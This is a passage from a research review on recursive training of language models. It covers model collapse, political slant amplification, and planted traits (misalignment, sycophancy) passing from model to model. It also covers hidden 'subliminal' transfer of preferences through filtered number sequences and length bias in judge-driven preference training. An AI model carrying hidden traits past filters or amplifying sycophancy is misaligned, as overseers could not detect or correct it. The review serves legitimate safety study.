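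Their intervention is more convincing. They chose training images that were far apart from one another instead of sampling at random, and later models copied less. In one comparison under fixed-budget accumulation, this reduced a standard measure of image error from 75.7 to 44.7 in the eighth round. For a set of faces, 65% of the images the procedure picked in that round were real, compared with the 12.5% that random sampling would have picked. The procedure had no information about which images were real, but real images tended to lie outside the clusters. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from the extra real data rather than from the spacing of the images, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

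### Which forms of language go first

The experiments on text so far have mostly measured quality as a single number. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* instead tracks particular features of language over ten generations of two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaMA-2 and Mistral. Training started afresh in each generation.

The paper groups 50 grammatical constructions by how common they are. By the tenth generation, the variety within the rarest quarter had fallen to 32% of its original value, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions and sentences like "it was the clerk who declined", lasted 4.2 generations on average, while plain syntactic ones lasted 8.7. Regular verb forms replaced irregular ones, with "wrung" becoming "wringed" by the third generation, although "went" mostly survived to the tenth.

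These results fit the idea that learners impose their own preference for simple patterns, but they also fit other explanations. Sampling error also removes rare forms first, and so do a temperature below 1 and top-p sampling, both of which this experiment used. According to the paper, the order in which forms are lost is only partly diagnostic.

The paper puts more weight on a measure of how systematically sentence structure follows meaning. Without any filter, this measure rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31. The initial rise doesn't fit a pattern of steady decay. The authors suspected that the loop might just be cleaning up irregular text at first, so they repeated it with artificial passages that were regular from the start. The measure still rose slightly, from 0.52 to 0.54, before falling to 0.33.

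They then tried two filters, each of which kept 70% of the passages. Keeping a random 70% made no clear difference, and the measure ended at 0.33. Keeping the 70% that a larger model found most useful for answering questions, checking consistency and writing summaries held the measure at 0.48. Since both filters discarded the same amount of text, the choice of passages must have made the difference. The second filter didn't fully preserve irregular verbs, presumably because a passage with "wringed" is as useful for answering a question as one with "wrung". These verbs declined by 15%, compared with 43% without a filter.

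The paper reports very large effects for all five of its predictions, but with only five runs per condition, the size of these effects calls for caution. For one prediction, the paper also oddly treats a flatter curve of word frequencies as a sign that the distribution has narrowed, when for a fixed vocabulary a flatter curve means that rare words have become relatively more common. The contrast between the two filters is most worth replicating because it directly affects how a developer should select generated text.

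### Several models writing one corpus

The web contains text from many models, and one supplier's models may write a large part of it. Liu and Han (2026), in *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, tested whether such a supplier would pull other models towards its own style. They used eight open models from six organisations, each with 1 to 3 billion parameters. In each of five generations, the models together wrote 2,100 short texts, and the researchers then trained each model on all of these texts, starting again from its original weights.

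With equal shares, all eight models drifted in the same direction. Common function words such as "the" and "of" fell from 211 per thousand words to 78, words grew longer, and texts often ended in chains of loosely related terms. None of the models fell into repetition, and their output stayed varied throughout by one standard check for repeated phrases.

The cause was a generation setting that, like the penalty Shumailov and colleagues tried, made a token less likely once a text had already used it. This affected function words most, because people repeat them most. Liu and Han removed the penalties and ran the loop again for four generations. This time function words became more common, the models began to repeat themselves, and by the end a filter for repetitive text was rejecting about half of the output. The direction of the drift in style therefore depended on a small technical choice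 that was applied in every round.

Next, Liu and Han gave a larger share of the pool to Phi-2, a Microsoft model. Its writing differed most from the others', so any pull towards it would be easy to see. Even when Phi-2 wrote 90% of the pool, the other models ended up no closer to it than they did with equal shares, though they drifted more slowly. The table gives the delay after five generations, compared with a second run with equal shares.

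| Who wrote the pool | Generations behind |
|---|---|
| Phi-2 28%, others equal | 0.1 and 0.7 (two runs) |
| Phi-2 50%, others equal | 0.8 and 1.3 |
| Phi-2 90%, others equal | 2.7 and 2.5 |
| SmolLM2 50%, others equal | 0.1 and 0.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B 50%, others equal | none (slightly ahead in both runs) |
| People 25%, Phi-2 37.5%, others equal | 1.5 (one run) |
| People 50%, Phi-2 25%, others equal | 2.4 (one run) |

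A dominant model's rate of drift seems to determine how fast the other models drift. Phi-2 drifted slowly when it wrote much of the pool, so the others kept receiving text from an earlier stage of drift. Qwen3-1.7B kept drifting and did not slow the others. Adding new human text in each generation also slowed the drift but did not change its direction. When half the pool was human text, the models still moved more than half as far as in the corresponding run without it.

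Whether the eight models became more alike depends on the encoder used to compare their texts. Liu and Han converted each text into a list of numbers with an encoder and measured the distances between models. The distances shrank by about four fifths over five generations with an encoder designed to compare meanings, but hardly changed with another. Any claim that recursive training makes models converge therefore has to specify in what respect.

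Vu and colleagues found the same benefit and drawback in language models as in their regression models. The language models learned concepts missing from their own original data, but their performance on shared tasks became more similar. According to Liu and Han, these models continued from their previous weights for fifteen generations, so the influence of other models could build up. Phi-2's neighbours instead returned to their original weights each time, which may be why they did not become more like it. Nobody has yet tested both setups with the same models, so this explanation remains a guess.

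### Why some human data wear out faster

Most of these experiments use one dataset, and the choice of dataset makes a large difference to the results. Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, ran the same loop on tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs. In each generation, they fine-tuned a model of 1 to 2 billion parameters on 4,000 texts from a growing pool, then added 4,000 more texts to the pool, some generated by that model and some new human ones. They ran 20 generations, picking the base model at random from four each time.

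For one set of tweets, quality and variety hardly changed when a sixteenth of the added text was generated. The losses grew as that share rose to a half, then levelled off. Quality and variety both fell considerably for one Reddit collection but only slightly for another. For Wikipedia, the losses were largest at intermediate shares, which Kovač and colleagues tentatively attribute to an interaction between human text and the models' biases.

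To find out what made the difference, the researchers divided four of the datasets into 800 clusters of similar texts, measured six properties of each cluster and ran 1,600 chains. The most consistent predictor was lexical diversity, or variety of wording, which was associated with larger losses in 11 of 18 analyses. Higher-quality text was generally associated with smaller losses. Greater variety of meaning was too in several analyses. When the researchers pooled all the data, it predicted a smaller loss of quality but had no clear relation to the loss of variety.

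The result for wording fits the theory. If writers use many different words in a fixed number of posts, each word occurs less often, so the models forget it sooner. However, Kovač and colleagues compared clusters that already differed in many ways, rather than varying only the wording of a text, so another property of the clusters could be responsible.

They also trained models on all three sources at once, to test whether poor data from one source, such as Reddit, would worsen the text generated for another, such as Wikipedia. Of 21 statistically significant relationships, 18 were within a source and three were between sources. Three is about what one would expect by chance, given 72 possible relationships between sources and a 5% false-positive rate. So, at least for small models with clearly labelled sources, bad data mostly affect the output for their own source. Good data from other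 sources also won't make up for poor posts from a forum. Averaging the results over all sources would hide these differences.

### From small loops to frontier models

These experiments are useful because the researcher controls the training loop. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues keep the old data and the loss stops rising, or Liu and Han remove a penalty and function words come back, the intervention is the obvious cause. Observing the web could not establish this, because many things change there at once.

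Running only five to twenty generations isn't a serious weakness, because most developers have produced fewer since generated text became common online. The small scale of the experiments is a bigger problem. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 32,000 times as many tokens as TinyStories contains. Kazdan and colleagues used a 27-billion-parameter model, which is much closer to current practice, but they only fine-tuned it, so their results are better evidence about post-training than about pretraining.

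Frontier models' training data are also collected differently from the data in these experiments. People decide which generated texts to publish, and they may stop using a model that writes badly, as Kovač and colleagues point out. Developers then filter what they collect and add new human text. Some of the experiments include fresh human data and one tests a filter for usefulness, but none combines these with pretraining at scale. An unfiltered loop therefore probably exaggerates the general loss of quality, and there is little support for applying OPT-125m's rate of decline to a frontier model.

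For rare abilities, the bias may be in the opposite direction. A model trained only on kindergarten stories has few unusual skills to lose, while a frontier model has many, such as knowledge of minor languages and obscure programming tools. A filter that selects text for general usefulness could remove the few human examples of such a skill along with the low-quality generated text.

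## Experiments that pass a disposition from model to model

A disposition can pass from one model to the next by imitation alone. One model writes text, and developers train another to reproduce it without using rewards or preferences to favour some replies over others. Any consistent change must come from how models generate text or how they learn from it. Researchers have run such loops to study political slant, social bias and traits they planted for the experiments.

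### Political slant in GPT-2

In *Bias Amplification* (2024), Wang, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on 1,518 American news articles. The articles came in equal numbers from outlets that AllSides, a company that rates media bias, places on the left, in the centre and on the right. The fine-tuned model wrote a 64-token continuation for every 64-token block of the articles, and the researchers trained it further on those continuations. They repeated this for ten generations and used a classifier to sort the output into left, centre and right.

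The share of right-leaning articles rose from 53.7% to a peak of 67.6%. GPT-2 seems to have leaned right even before fine-tuning, when the classifier labelled 47.9% of its continuations of the same balanced articles as centre and 46.8% as right, leaving only about 5% for the left. The writing also deteriorated and was largely incoherent by the tenth generation. The classifier scored 0.92 out of 1 on human-written articles, but that gives little assurance that it can detect political leaning in largely incoherent text.

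Two further runs avoided most of the deterioration by keeping real data. In one, each round included a random 10% of the real articles, and in the other, the training set accumulated. At generation ten the right-leaning shares were 41.9% and 42.7%. The slant had shrunk, but both shares were still above the one third in the real articles.

Wang and colleagues got a different result when they started from 1,518 articles that were all labelled centre, again keeping 10% of them in each round. The quality of the writing did not decline, but the centre share rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. They conclude that keeping real data can prevent collapse without preventing bias amplification. A milder reading is that the model moved closer to its training data, since a perfect copy of those articles would have scored close to 100%. Its slant grew only relative to a politically balanced press. In these experiments,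 slant grew without collapse only when the real data had the same slant.

Wang and colleagues also argue in theory that slant and collapse have separate causes. They split a model's parameters into an unbiased part and a biased part $\theta_b$, and define

$$c=\left(\frac{\theta_b}{\lVert\theta_b\rVert}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla L,$$

where $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the training loss. Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so if $c$ is negative, each step enlarges the biased part unless something in the loss function prevents it. This is true but doesn't help much with prediction, because it leaves open when $c$ will be negative.

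Their simulation is more informative. The true distribution is a curve between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.5, and the learner starts with a biased curve whose mean is 0.6. In every round, the learner fits a new curve to 10,000 samples, giving more weight to those its previous curve considered likely. Over ten rounds the estimate moved towards 0.6 and narrowed, although sampling error was negligible. The true curve is proportional to $x(1-x)$ and the biased one to $x^2(1-x)$, so the first weighted fit is proportional to their product, $x^3(1-x)^2$, which peaks at 0.6. Each later round squares the curve, giving $x^6(1-x)^4$, then $x^{12}(1-x)^8$ and so on, which narrows it around the same peak. Sampling at a temperature of one half would have the same effect. Slant can therefore grow without sampling error if every round favours what the last model already found likely. The simulation assumes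 this weighting and does not test whether real training includes anything similar.

Wang and colleagues compared 66 fine-tuned versions of GPT-2. Of the model's 9,216 neurons, 3,243 had weights that correlated with slant and 1,033 had weights that correlated with text quality, with 389 in both groups. If the two groups were unrelated, about 364 neurons would be in both, so the result counts against a single shared cause. But with so many tests at the 5% level, about 460 neurons would pass by chance, which is nearly half the size of the quality group, and that much noise would hide part of any real overlap.

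### When the average and the extremes move separately

A single score for political slant can hide changes in the range of opinion. Kovač and colleagues ran their training loop on tweets by US senators, in five mixtures ranging from entirely right-wing to entirely left-wing. Each generation again started from a fresh base model, and a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, rated the political lean of the output.

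When the human tweets were strongly left-wing or right-wing, the average slant weakened. A moderate left-wing slant became stronger, while a moderate right-wing slant turned into a left-wing one. In all these cases, extreme tweets on both sides became rarer and neutral ones more common, while the shares of mildly partisan tweets stayed about the same.

Kovač and colleagues suggest that neutral tweets gradually replaced extreme ones. A small example shows how this could produce such a mixed pattern. Suppose 60 out of 100 tweets are mildly left-wing, with a score of −2, ten are strongly right-wing, with a score of +10, and the other 30 are neutral. The average is −0.2. If neutral tweets replace the ten extreme ones, the average becomes −1.2, so the left-wing slant has grown even though no tweet is further left than before. If there are 20 extreme tweets and 20 neutral ones to begin with, the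 same process moves the average from +0.8 to −1.2, so the slant changes from right-wing to left-wing.

The pattern would also be consistent with a pull towards one point somewhat left of centre, which might be the base models' own leaning. Theory predicts such a pull when every generation starts with the same prior. Kovač and colleagues didn't test this directly, and a leaning in the judge could produce a similar pattern. Still, their small models drifted left while GPT-2 drifted right, so imitation doesn't push all models in the same political direction.

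### Sampling an answer or picking the likeliest

Social bias can grow in a similar loop even when the models only sort or label. *Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) uses the term model-induced distribution shift for the changes that occur when earlier models' outputs enter later training sets. Wyllie and colleagues found that models can lose accuracy and fairness over generations. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, the classifiers increasingly favoured one label.

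Classifiers are especially prone to this because they normally give the single most probable answer. Suppose that 60% of the nurses in a set of biographies are women, and a model that has learned this frequency fills in missing pronouns. If it samples from its probabilities, it writes "she" for about 60% of the nurses, and the next model learns roughly the right frequency. If it always picks the more probable pronoun, it writes "she" for all of them, and the next model learns that every nurse is a woman. *Data Feedback Loops* finds that the amount of bias amplification depends closely on whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training distribution.

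This may help to explain the GPT-2 result. Wang and colleagues generated text by always taking the most probable token, by beam search, and by top-p sampling. The rightward slant grew with all three methods, so no single one explains the growth. But all three favour probable text, and none draws from the model's full distribution.

A short calculation shows why that could matter. If a model trains on faithful samples of its own output, the average direction of training is

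$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)\big]=\sum_x\nabla_\theta\,p_\theta(x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

The pushes from different samples cancel on average, so at the start of the round the quantity $c$ in Wang and colleagues' theory is zero apart from sampling error. When a generation method drops unlikely text, they no longer cancel, and training pushes the model further towards whatever was already common. Real training departs from this ideal in several ways; for instance, GPT-2 continued human text but then trained on the continuations themselves. Even so, the calculation suggests that imitation has no built-in tendency to exaggerate.

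### Seven planted traits

Roe and colleagues tested imitation with seven traits and newer models of up to 70 billion parameters. Misalignment, misanthropy, hopelessness and sycophancy were plainly harmful or unpleasant. The other three traits were a mystical effusiveness labelled "bliss", a superstitious optimism labelled "lucky", and pessimism about the chip-maker NVIDIA's shares. When asked what to do with a work bonus, a misaligned model might recommend putting all of it into one technology start-up.

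They first fine-tuned an initial model on examples of the trait that another language model had written. The resulting seed model then answered open-ended questions about personal dilemmas, and they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the initial model on its answers. This copy wrote the data for the next cycle. If $M_0$ is the initial model and $D_j$ the data for cycle $j$, each new model is

$$M_j=\text{FT}(M_0,D_j),\qquad D_{j+1}\sim M_j,$$

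where FT stands for fine-tuning.

In a second set of experiments, models wrote free-form documents instead of answers, which is closer to how generated text enters pretraining. These runs covered only bliss, misalignment and the NVIDIA belief, because the other traits are hard to define for documents.

Roe and colleagues' 15-point rule for amplification requires only one high score from the fourth cycle on, so runs that fluctuate can meet it more easily. But it can't detect amplification in a seed model that already scores above 85.

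Traits mostly held steady or faded. Of the 270 document runs, 12 met the definition of amplification, or about 4%. The results depended heavily on the amount of data, as these examples show:

| Trait and kind of text | Seed examples | New examples per cycle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky, answers | 24 | 30 or 40 | Amplification |
| Lucky, answers | 26 | 30 or 40 | Decay to near zero by cycle 6 |
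| Bliss, answers | Large set | 250 or 1,000 | Maintenance |
| Misalignment, documents | 200 | 30 | Amplification |
| Misalignment, documents | 200 | 50 | Maintenance or decay |

Two extra seed examples seem unlikely to reverse a real tendency, so chance is a better explanation. Suppose a trait appears in half of a model's replies, and each generation copies the trait's frequency from a sample of 30 of the previous generation's replies. After four generations, sampling error alone gives the rate a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points, so about one chain in five would show a rise of 15 points or more. With 1,000 replies, the standard deviation is about 3 points, and such a rise would almost never happen. These figures aren't predictions for Roe and colleagues' runs, because a judge's score is not a frequency and real traits may fade as models copy them. But the pattern in those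 runs is similar, with amplification in some small runs and stability in large ones.

Roe and colleagues checked this by repeating four cases of amplification in answers, ten times each, with new random seeds. When they reused the original seed model, the lucky trait grew in none of the ten repeats and sycophancy grew in five. When they also retrained the seed model, the original growth never recurred. The growth in sycophancy therefore seems to have depended on something peculiar to one seed model. Ten repeats without growth are still compatible with a true probability of growth of about a quarter, so these results can't rule out a modest tendency to amplify. Amplification was somewhat more repeatable in the document runs. In one case of amplified misalignment, several runs with a different batch size or learning rate also showed growth, although most showed decay.

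Where traits did grow, the writing usually got worse. The misaligned documents turned into strings of short insults, and in other runs sentences shrank or emojis replaced words. Roe and colleagues regard this as partial protection, since people would notice and stop using such a model. It protects less well against a trait that is harmful at moderate strength, such as a tendency to give bad financial advice, because the model can do harm while still writing coherently.

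Several features of the experiments limit how far the findings generalise. The judge scored replies to only 12 questions per trait, each in a single exchange. The datasets were far smaller than those used in commercial training, although the traits stayed stable rather than growing when the experiments used larger ones. The researchers had also planted the traits with a small number of examples, so the traits may have been shallower than habits a model learns from trillions of words. However, Roe and colleagues chose open-ended questions, which favoured amplification by giving the traits plenty of room to appear, and amplification was still rare.

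### Why GPT-2's slant grew and most planted traits didn't

Roe and colleagues, like Wang and colleagues, trained models to imitate earlier output, but the two groups came to nearly opposite conclusions. The most obvious difference between the experiments is which weights each round started from. Wang and colleagues kept training the same GPT-2, so each round built on the changes from the last. Roe and colleagues returned to the initial model each time, so changes could carry over only through the generated text.

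Roe and colleagues' preference-training experiments point to the same cause, since amplification was common when each model continued training from the previous one's weights and mostly disappeared when each started fresh. But preference training also pushes a model away from the replies that weren't preferred, so the comparison doesn't settle what effect inherited weights have under pure imitation.

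It also matters whether the initial model already had the disposition. GPT-2 produced much more right-leaning than left-leaning text before the experiment, so its original weights and its generated data both favoured right-leaning text. With a planted trait such as bliss, only the data favours the trait, because the initial model barely shows it.

Tail-cutting could then have made GPT-2's existing leaning grow, with continued training preserving each increase. This seems the most likely explanation, but nobody has varied the weights, the origin of the trait and the generation method one at a time. An experiment on GPT-2 with fresh starts and plain sampling could test much of it and would need little compute.

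The findings also conflict less than the main results suggest. In the balanced GPT-2 experiment, slant grew when the text was losing coherence and shrank when real articles kept it coherent. Roe and colleagues likewise found that growth under imitation usually came with a loss of coherence. Neither study clearly shows a model that imitated its predecessors, wrote as well as before and moved steadily away from all its real data.

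### Traits carried by numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, showed that a model can acquire a trait from another model's output even after every reference to the trait has been removed, an effect called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved a particular animal, such as the cat, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a student on 10,000 of the remaining sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the teacher's choice more often than it had before fine-tuning.

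The effect normally requires the teacher and student to share the same original weights, and a simplified version of a theorem by Cloud and colleagues shows why that matters. Suppose both models start from the same weights, and training has moved the teacher's by a small amount $\tau$. Let the matrix $J$ describe how the model's outputs on some set of inputs respond to small changes in its weights. On those inputs, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\tau$. If the student takes one small gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by $s=\eta J^\top J\tau$, where $\eta$ is a positive step size. Then

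$$\tau\cdot s=\eta\,\lVert J\tau\rVert^2\ge0.$$

Training on any inputs, even lists of numbers, can't move the student against the direction the teacher moved. If the two models start from different weights, the same output might correspond to quite different internal changes, and the argument fails. The theorem also doesn't establish how large the effect is, and it may be zero. Real fine-tuning takes more and larger steps than the theorem covers.

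Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, object that the effect depends on low-rank adaptation, which trains two thin matrices instead of all the weights. They used this method to teach Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B to prefer wolves, and varied the rank of the matrices. Before training, the model named a wolf in 8.9% of its replies. Students named one in 1% of replies at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. The effect peaked at other ranks for other animals and did not appear at any rank for dolphins. Full fine-tuning eliminated it.

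Transmission also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a user's message. Students trained at rank 8 with a prompt calling them ChatGPT named a wolf in 98% of replies under that prompt, but in 1% under Qwen's default prompt. When Nief and colleagues trained students with the default prompt and then applied the trained matrices only at the word "Qwen", the students still showed most of their preference for cats or eagles. Training had apparently made the model's own name a cue for the preference.

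Their evidence shows that subliminal transfer is fragile, but calling it an "artifact" may be too dismissive. Developers use low-rank fine-tuning, so a trait could spread that way even if full training blocks it. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose workings the company doesn't disclose. The objection is stronger for pretraining, which adjusts every weight, and there is little reason to expect a cat preference hidden in numbers to persist through that.

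### An owl preference over ten generations

Earlier experiments on subliminal learning covered only one step from teacher to student. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, continued the process for ten generations. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-7B on 90 examples of a preference for owls, then had each copy produce 30,000 number sequences. Every later generation started as a fresh copy of the original model and trained only on its predecessor's sequences, after a filter removed anything containing words.

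Vo and colleagues measured the preference by asking each model to choose an animal and counting the replies that mentioned owls. They worded the request 20 different ways and used each wording three times. Averaged over the three chains, the share of replies mentioning owls fell from 100% in the teachers to 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth. That last figure is still clearly above the original model's, which never mentioned an owl in 300 replies.

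The biggest loss came in the first step, when the training data changed from text about owls to numbers. After that, the rate fell by about 10% of its value per generation on average, and more slowly towards the end. One possible reason is that a preference consists of many small changes in the network, some of which survive copying better than others. The fragile ones would disappear early, leaving the durable ones. Ten generations are too few to show whether the rate eventually reaches zero or levels off above it.

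Vo and colleagues also looked inside the models. For each question $q$, they compared a model's activations $h(M,q)$ with those of the original model and measured

$$\pi(M,q)=\hat v^\top\big[h(M,q)-h(M_{\text{original}},q)\big].$$

$\hat v$ is the average direction in which owl training moved the teachers of the other two chains. The average excludes the chain's own teacher so that its peculiarities can't inflate the result. At one of the later layers, the tenth generation still had 57.5% of the teacher's reading, even though only 21.1% of its replies mentioned owls.

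The gap was wider when Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt. None of the tenth-generation models' 180 replies mentioned an owl, but the internal reading stayed positive for every question. The teachers still mentioned owls in most of their replies without the prompt, so the questions could reveal the preference.

A positive reading is weak evidence by itself, because it might reflect some general effect of training on numbers. This is less likely because readings were close to zero in two comparison chains, one that began with no owl training and one in which the trait died out at the first step. More convincingly, Vo and colleagues took the direction in which a tenth-generation student differed from the original model and added it to the original model's activations. With no system prompt, the original model then mentioned owls in 18.9% of its replies, compared with none when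 they used directions from the two comparison chains. The students had evidently kept information that could produce the preference, even where they never expressed it.

As in Kaplan's experiment, answers under one setting did not reveal a change inside the model. The internal test is hard to use in practice because it requires access to the original teachers, or at least a good idea of what to look for, and a developer worried about an unknown trait has neither.

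The percentages apply only to the chains that Vo and colleagues selected. They fixed one random seed in advance and chose the other two because most of those teachers' output passed the filter. Eight teachers trained identically except for the seed all mentioned owls every time, but the share of their output that passed ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. When little of a teacher's output passes, the first student has little to learn from, which is how the trait died out in the failed chain. The experiment shows that a trait can last for ten generations, but a typical chain might lose it much sooner.

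Counting how often a student answers "owl" may also miss a preference that changes as it is passed on. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, tested 30 possible answers at a time and found that a student often moved towards a trait close to its teacher's. For example, after training on numbers from a teacher that preferred emerald, a student's probability of answering "green" could rise by a larger factor than its probability of answering "emerald". Some other answer gained more than the teacher's own in 75.3% of 900 cases. The teacher's answer still gained the most in about a quarter of cases, compared with one in 30 by chance, so the transfer does favour the teacher's trait, though imprecisely.

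Zhao and Zhong studied single steps with rank-8 matrices. Over many steps, such errors might add up, and a chain that began with a preference for emerald could end with one for green, or with no colour preference. A test for the original trait would show decay in either case, but the difference could matter for values. A habit of refusing dangerous requests might turn into a habit of refusing anything that mentions danger, and a count of harmful requests refused would show no change.

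### What a fresh start restores

Roe and colleagues, like Vo and colleagues, start every generation from the same finished model, which already has dispositions. Each new student's dispositions therefore fall between that model's and those in its teacher's output. If each student keeps a share $r$ of its teacher's difference from the starting model, then after $k$ generations the difference is $r^k$ times the original.

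Vo and colleagues' owl rate corresponds to an $r$ of about 0.9 after the first generation. In some of Roe and colleagues' runs with enough data, bliss stayed roughly level for 20 cycles, so $r$ must have been very close to 1. At 0.95, the trait would have lost almost two thirds of its strength by then. For a trait to keep growing, $r$ must be above 1, which means that students show the trait more strongly than their teachers.

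Pretraining doesn't have this anchor. A model trained from random weights doesn't start as a finished assistant, so it gets its dispositions from the data and from later training. Fresh starts in the experiments may therefore make traits fade faster than they would if the same text were in a new model's pretraining data. But pretraining data would normally also include vast amounts of human text without the trait, which would dilute it. The document experiments only fine-tuned existing models on small datasets, so they can't show which effect would be stronger.

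Decay can also weaken traits that a developer wants to keep. Roe and colleagues' results are easy to read as reassuring because none of their seven traits is desirable. Suppose the original model refuses half of all harmful requests, and a developer has trained a copy to refuse 95%. With fresh starts and an $r$ of 0.9, the refusal rate falls to about 66% after ten generations, much as mixing in web text eroded refusals in the earlier example.

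## Experiments that keep updating one model on its own output

To improve a deployed assistant, a provider can keep training its latest weights on new comparisons between replies. Because each round continues from the last instead of starting afresh, the model isn't reset towards its original dispositions, and the comparisons may push it in the same direction every round.

### Preferring the latest model to the first

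Roe and colleagues simulated this situation with Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model. They first trained it on 100 preference pairs that favoured one of four traits: luck, bliss, misalignment or misanthropy. Each later cycle started from the previous cycle's weights and used 40 to 160 new pairs, which always ranked the latest model's reply above the initial model's. The design represents users who consistently prefer the newest version.

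Bliss grew strongly, misanthropy moderately and misalignment very little. The lucky trait rose or held steady under most combinations of dataset size and $\beta$, and in some runs reached an extreme. The lucky and blissful runs began at about the initial model's score, so the judge could hardly detect the effect of the first 100 pairs, but later cycles enlarged it.

When traits grew under imitation, the writing usually became incoherent, but here the judge's coherence scores mostly stayed high. Roe and colleagues also measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each point in a reply. It rose along with the lucky trait, so the model was not settling on a few stock phrases. It fell only in three runs with low $\beta$, which also lost coherence. However, in one representative run, the writing had degraded to very short sentences by the fourth cycle, although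 the coherence score had dropped only slightly.

Roe and colleagues repeated the experiment with a fresh start in every cycle. The lucky trait and misanthropy no longer rose significantly above the initial model's level. The one exception was when they combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset in each cycle, and even then growth stopped after the second cycle.

### Why the difference compounds

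At the start of a cycle, DPO moves the weights on average in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y^+)-\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y^-),$$

where $y^+$ is the chosen reply and $y^-$ the rejected one. As in the earlier calculation for imitation, a model's own samples exert no average push on its weights. With continued training, the chosen replies come from the model that is being trained, so their pushes cancel. The whole average push comes from the rejected replies, and it points away from the initial model.

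With a fresh start, the model being trained is the initial model, so the pushes from the rejected replies cancel instead. That leaves only the push towards the latest model's replies, which is ordinary imitation. This is exact only for the first step and for replies sampled at a temperature of 1, whereas Roe and colleagues used 0.8. Even so, the effect of the same preference pairs evidently depends on the starting weights.

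A simple calculation extends this over several cycles. Let $d_j$ be the amount by which model $j$ shows a trait more than the initial model, and suppose that each cycle adds a fraction $\kappa$ of the difference between the chosen and rejected replies. Then

$$d_j=(1+\kappa)\,d_{j-1}\ \text{ with continued training},\qquad d_j=\kappa\,d_{j-1}\ \text{ with fresh starts}.$$

If $\kappa$ is 0.4, five cycles of continued training make the difference 5.4 times as large, while five fresh starts reduce it to 1% of its original size. More intensive training raises $\kappa$, and if $\kappa$ exceeds 1, even fresh starts amplify the trait. That may explain the exception above. The growth could then stop because DPO's updates shrink once the model easily distinguishes the chosen replies from the rejected ones.

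The penalty controlled by $\beta$ doesn't prevent the compounding, because it holds each model close to the one its cycle started from. With continued training, that is the previous model, so the total distance from the initial model can keep growing even when each cycle makes only a small change.

A developer may be more likely to compare recent versions with each other than with the original. Roe and colleagues also tried this by taking the rejected replies from the model before the latest one, and the lucky trait still grew reliably. In the simple calculation, the trait keeps growing as long as each model shows it more than its predecessor, but the growth slows if $\kappa$ is below 1.

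Inherited weights alone don't seem to be enough to cause amplification. Roe and colleagues found no significant amplification when they kept training one Qwen3-4B model on documents it had written, with no rejected examples. They also compared fresh starts with inherited weights in supervised training on a hopeless persona, using settings that had already produced growth. When they reused the seed model, hopelessness grew in 20 of 30 repeats with fresh starts and in 16 of 30 with inherited weights. When they retrained the seed model, hopelessness grew in none of the repeats. These results suggest that inherited weights don't fully explain GPT-2's growing political slant, although GPT-2 had that slant before the experiment and these models did not.

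The preference experiment doesn't test whether users favour the newest model, because Roe and colleagues built that preference into the data. Training therefore reinforced anything that distinguished the latest model from the initial one, including short sentences. The experiment also used only one small model and low-rank fine-tuning. It is good evidence that a consistent preference can compound, but it doesn't show which traits users would reinforce. Roe and colleagues advise providers to watch for traits that people tend to rate highly, such as exaggerated positivity and excessive hedging.

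### When a judge chooses

Preference training often compares several replies from the same model, so how the model changes depends on who or what ranks them. Ren and colleagues tested this with Llama-2-7B and Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human preferences between replies. In each round, the model wrote several replies to a prompt, another language model ranked them by helpfulness, and DPO trained the model to prefer the best reply over the worst.

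The replies kept getting longer and became much longer than those of the fine-tuned starting model or of a model trained with RLHF without this loop. At the same time, GPT-4 chose them over the starting model's replies more and more often.

Ren and colleagues interpret the growth as amplification of a bias the model already had. Selection by the judge is at least as good an explanation, since language models tend to prefer longer answers. Suppose replies average 200 words with a standard deviation of 40, and the judge picks the longer of two replies 60% of the time. The chosen replies then average about 204 words and the rejected ones about 196. The difference is small, but it favors longer replies in every round. GPT-4 may also prefer longer answers, in which case part of the apparent improvement in helpfulness is not real.

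When the researchers told the judge to prefer concise answers, the replies lengthened more slowly and remained helpful, but demanding too much brevity made them much less helpful. This remedy depends on knowing which bias to correct, and Ren and colleagues point out that hidden biases can grow in the same way.

Language models tend to favour their own writing, and this bias may be especially hard to correct when a model judges its own work. In tests with six models on translation, constrained writing and mathematics, repeated self-revision made the output more fluent and easier to understand but also strengthened the bias. Larger model size and accurate outside feedback reduced the bias. Self-revision doesn't change a model's weights, so these tests show how a model's judgement can go wrong, but not what training on that judgement would do.

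*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* addresses a problem with models that learn from their own rewards. Such a model can be confident in a wrong answer, reward it, and so become more likely to repeat it. The paper attributes this to noise in the rewards, their close dependence on the model's predictions, and an imbalance between over-rewarding wrong answers and under-rewarding right ones.

Suppose the shop's model gives a refund deadline of 14 days in 60% of its replies and the correct 30 days in the rest. If the model gives the more common answer a reward 0.5 higher than the other and selects from a very large number of replies, the wrong deadline appears in about 95% of replies after five rounds. The shop could stop this by checking the deadline against its written policy, but, as noted earlier, there is no such check for refusals.

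### A harmless cue that erodes refusals

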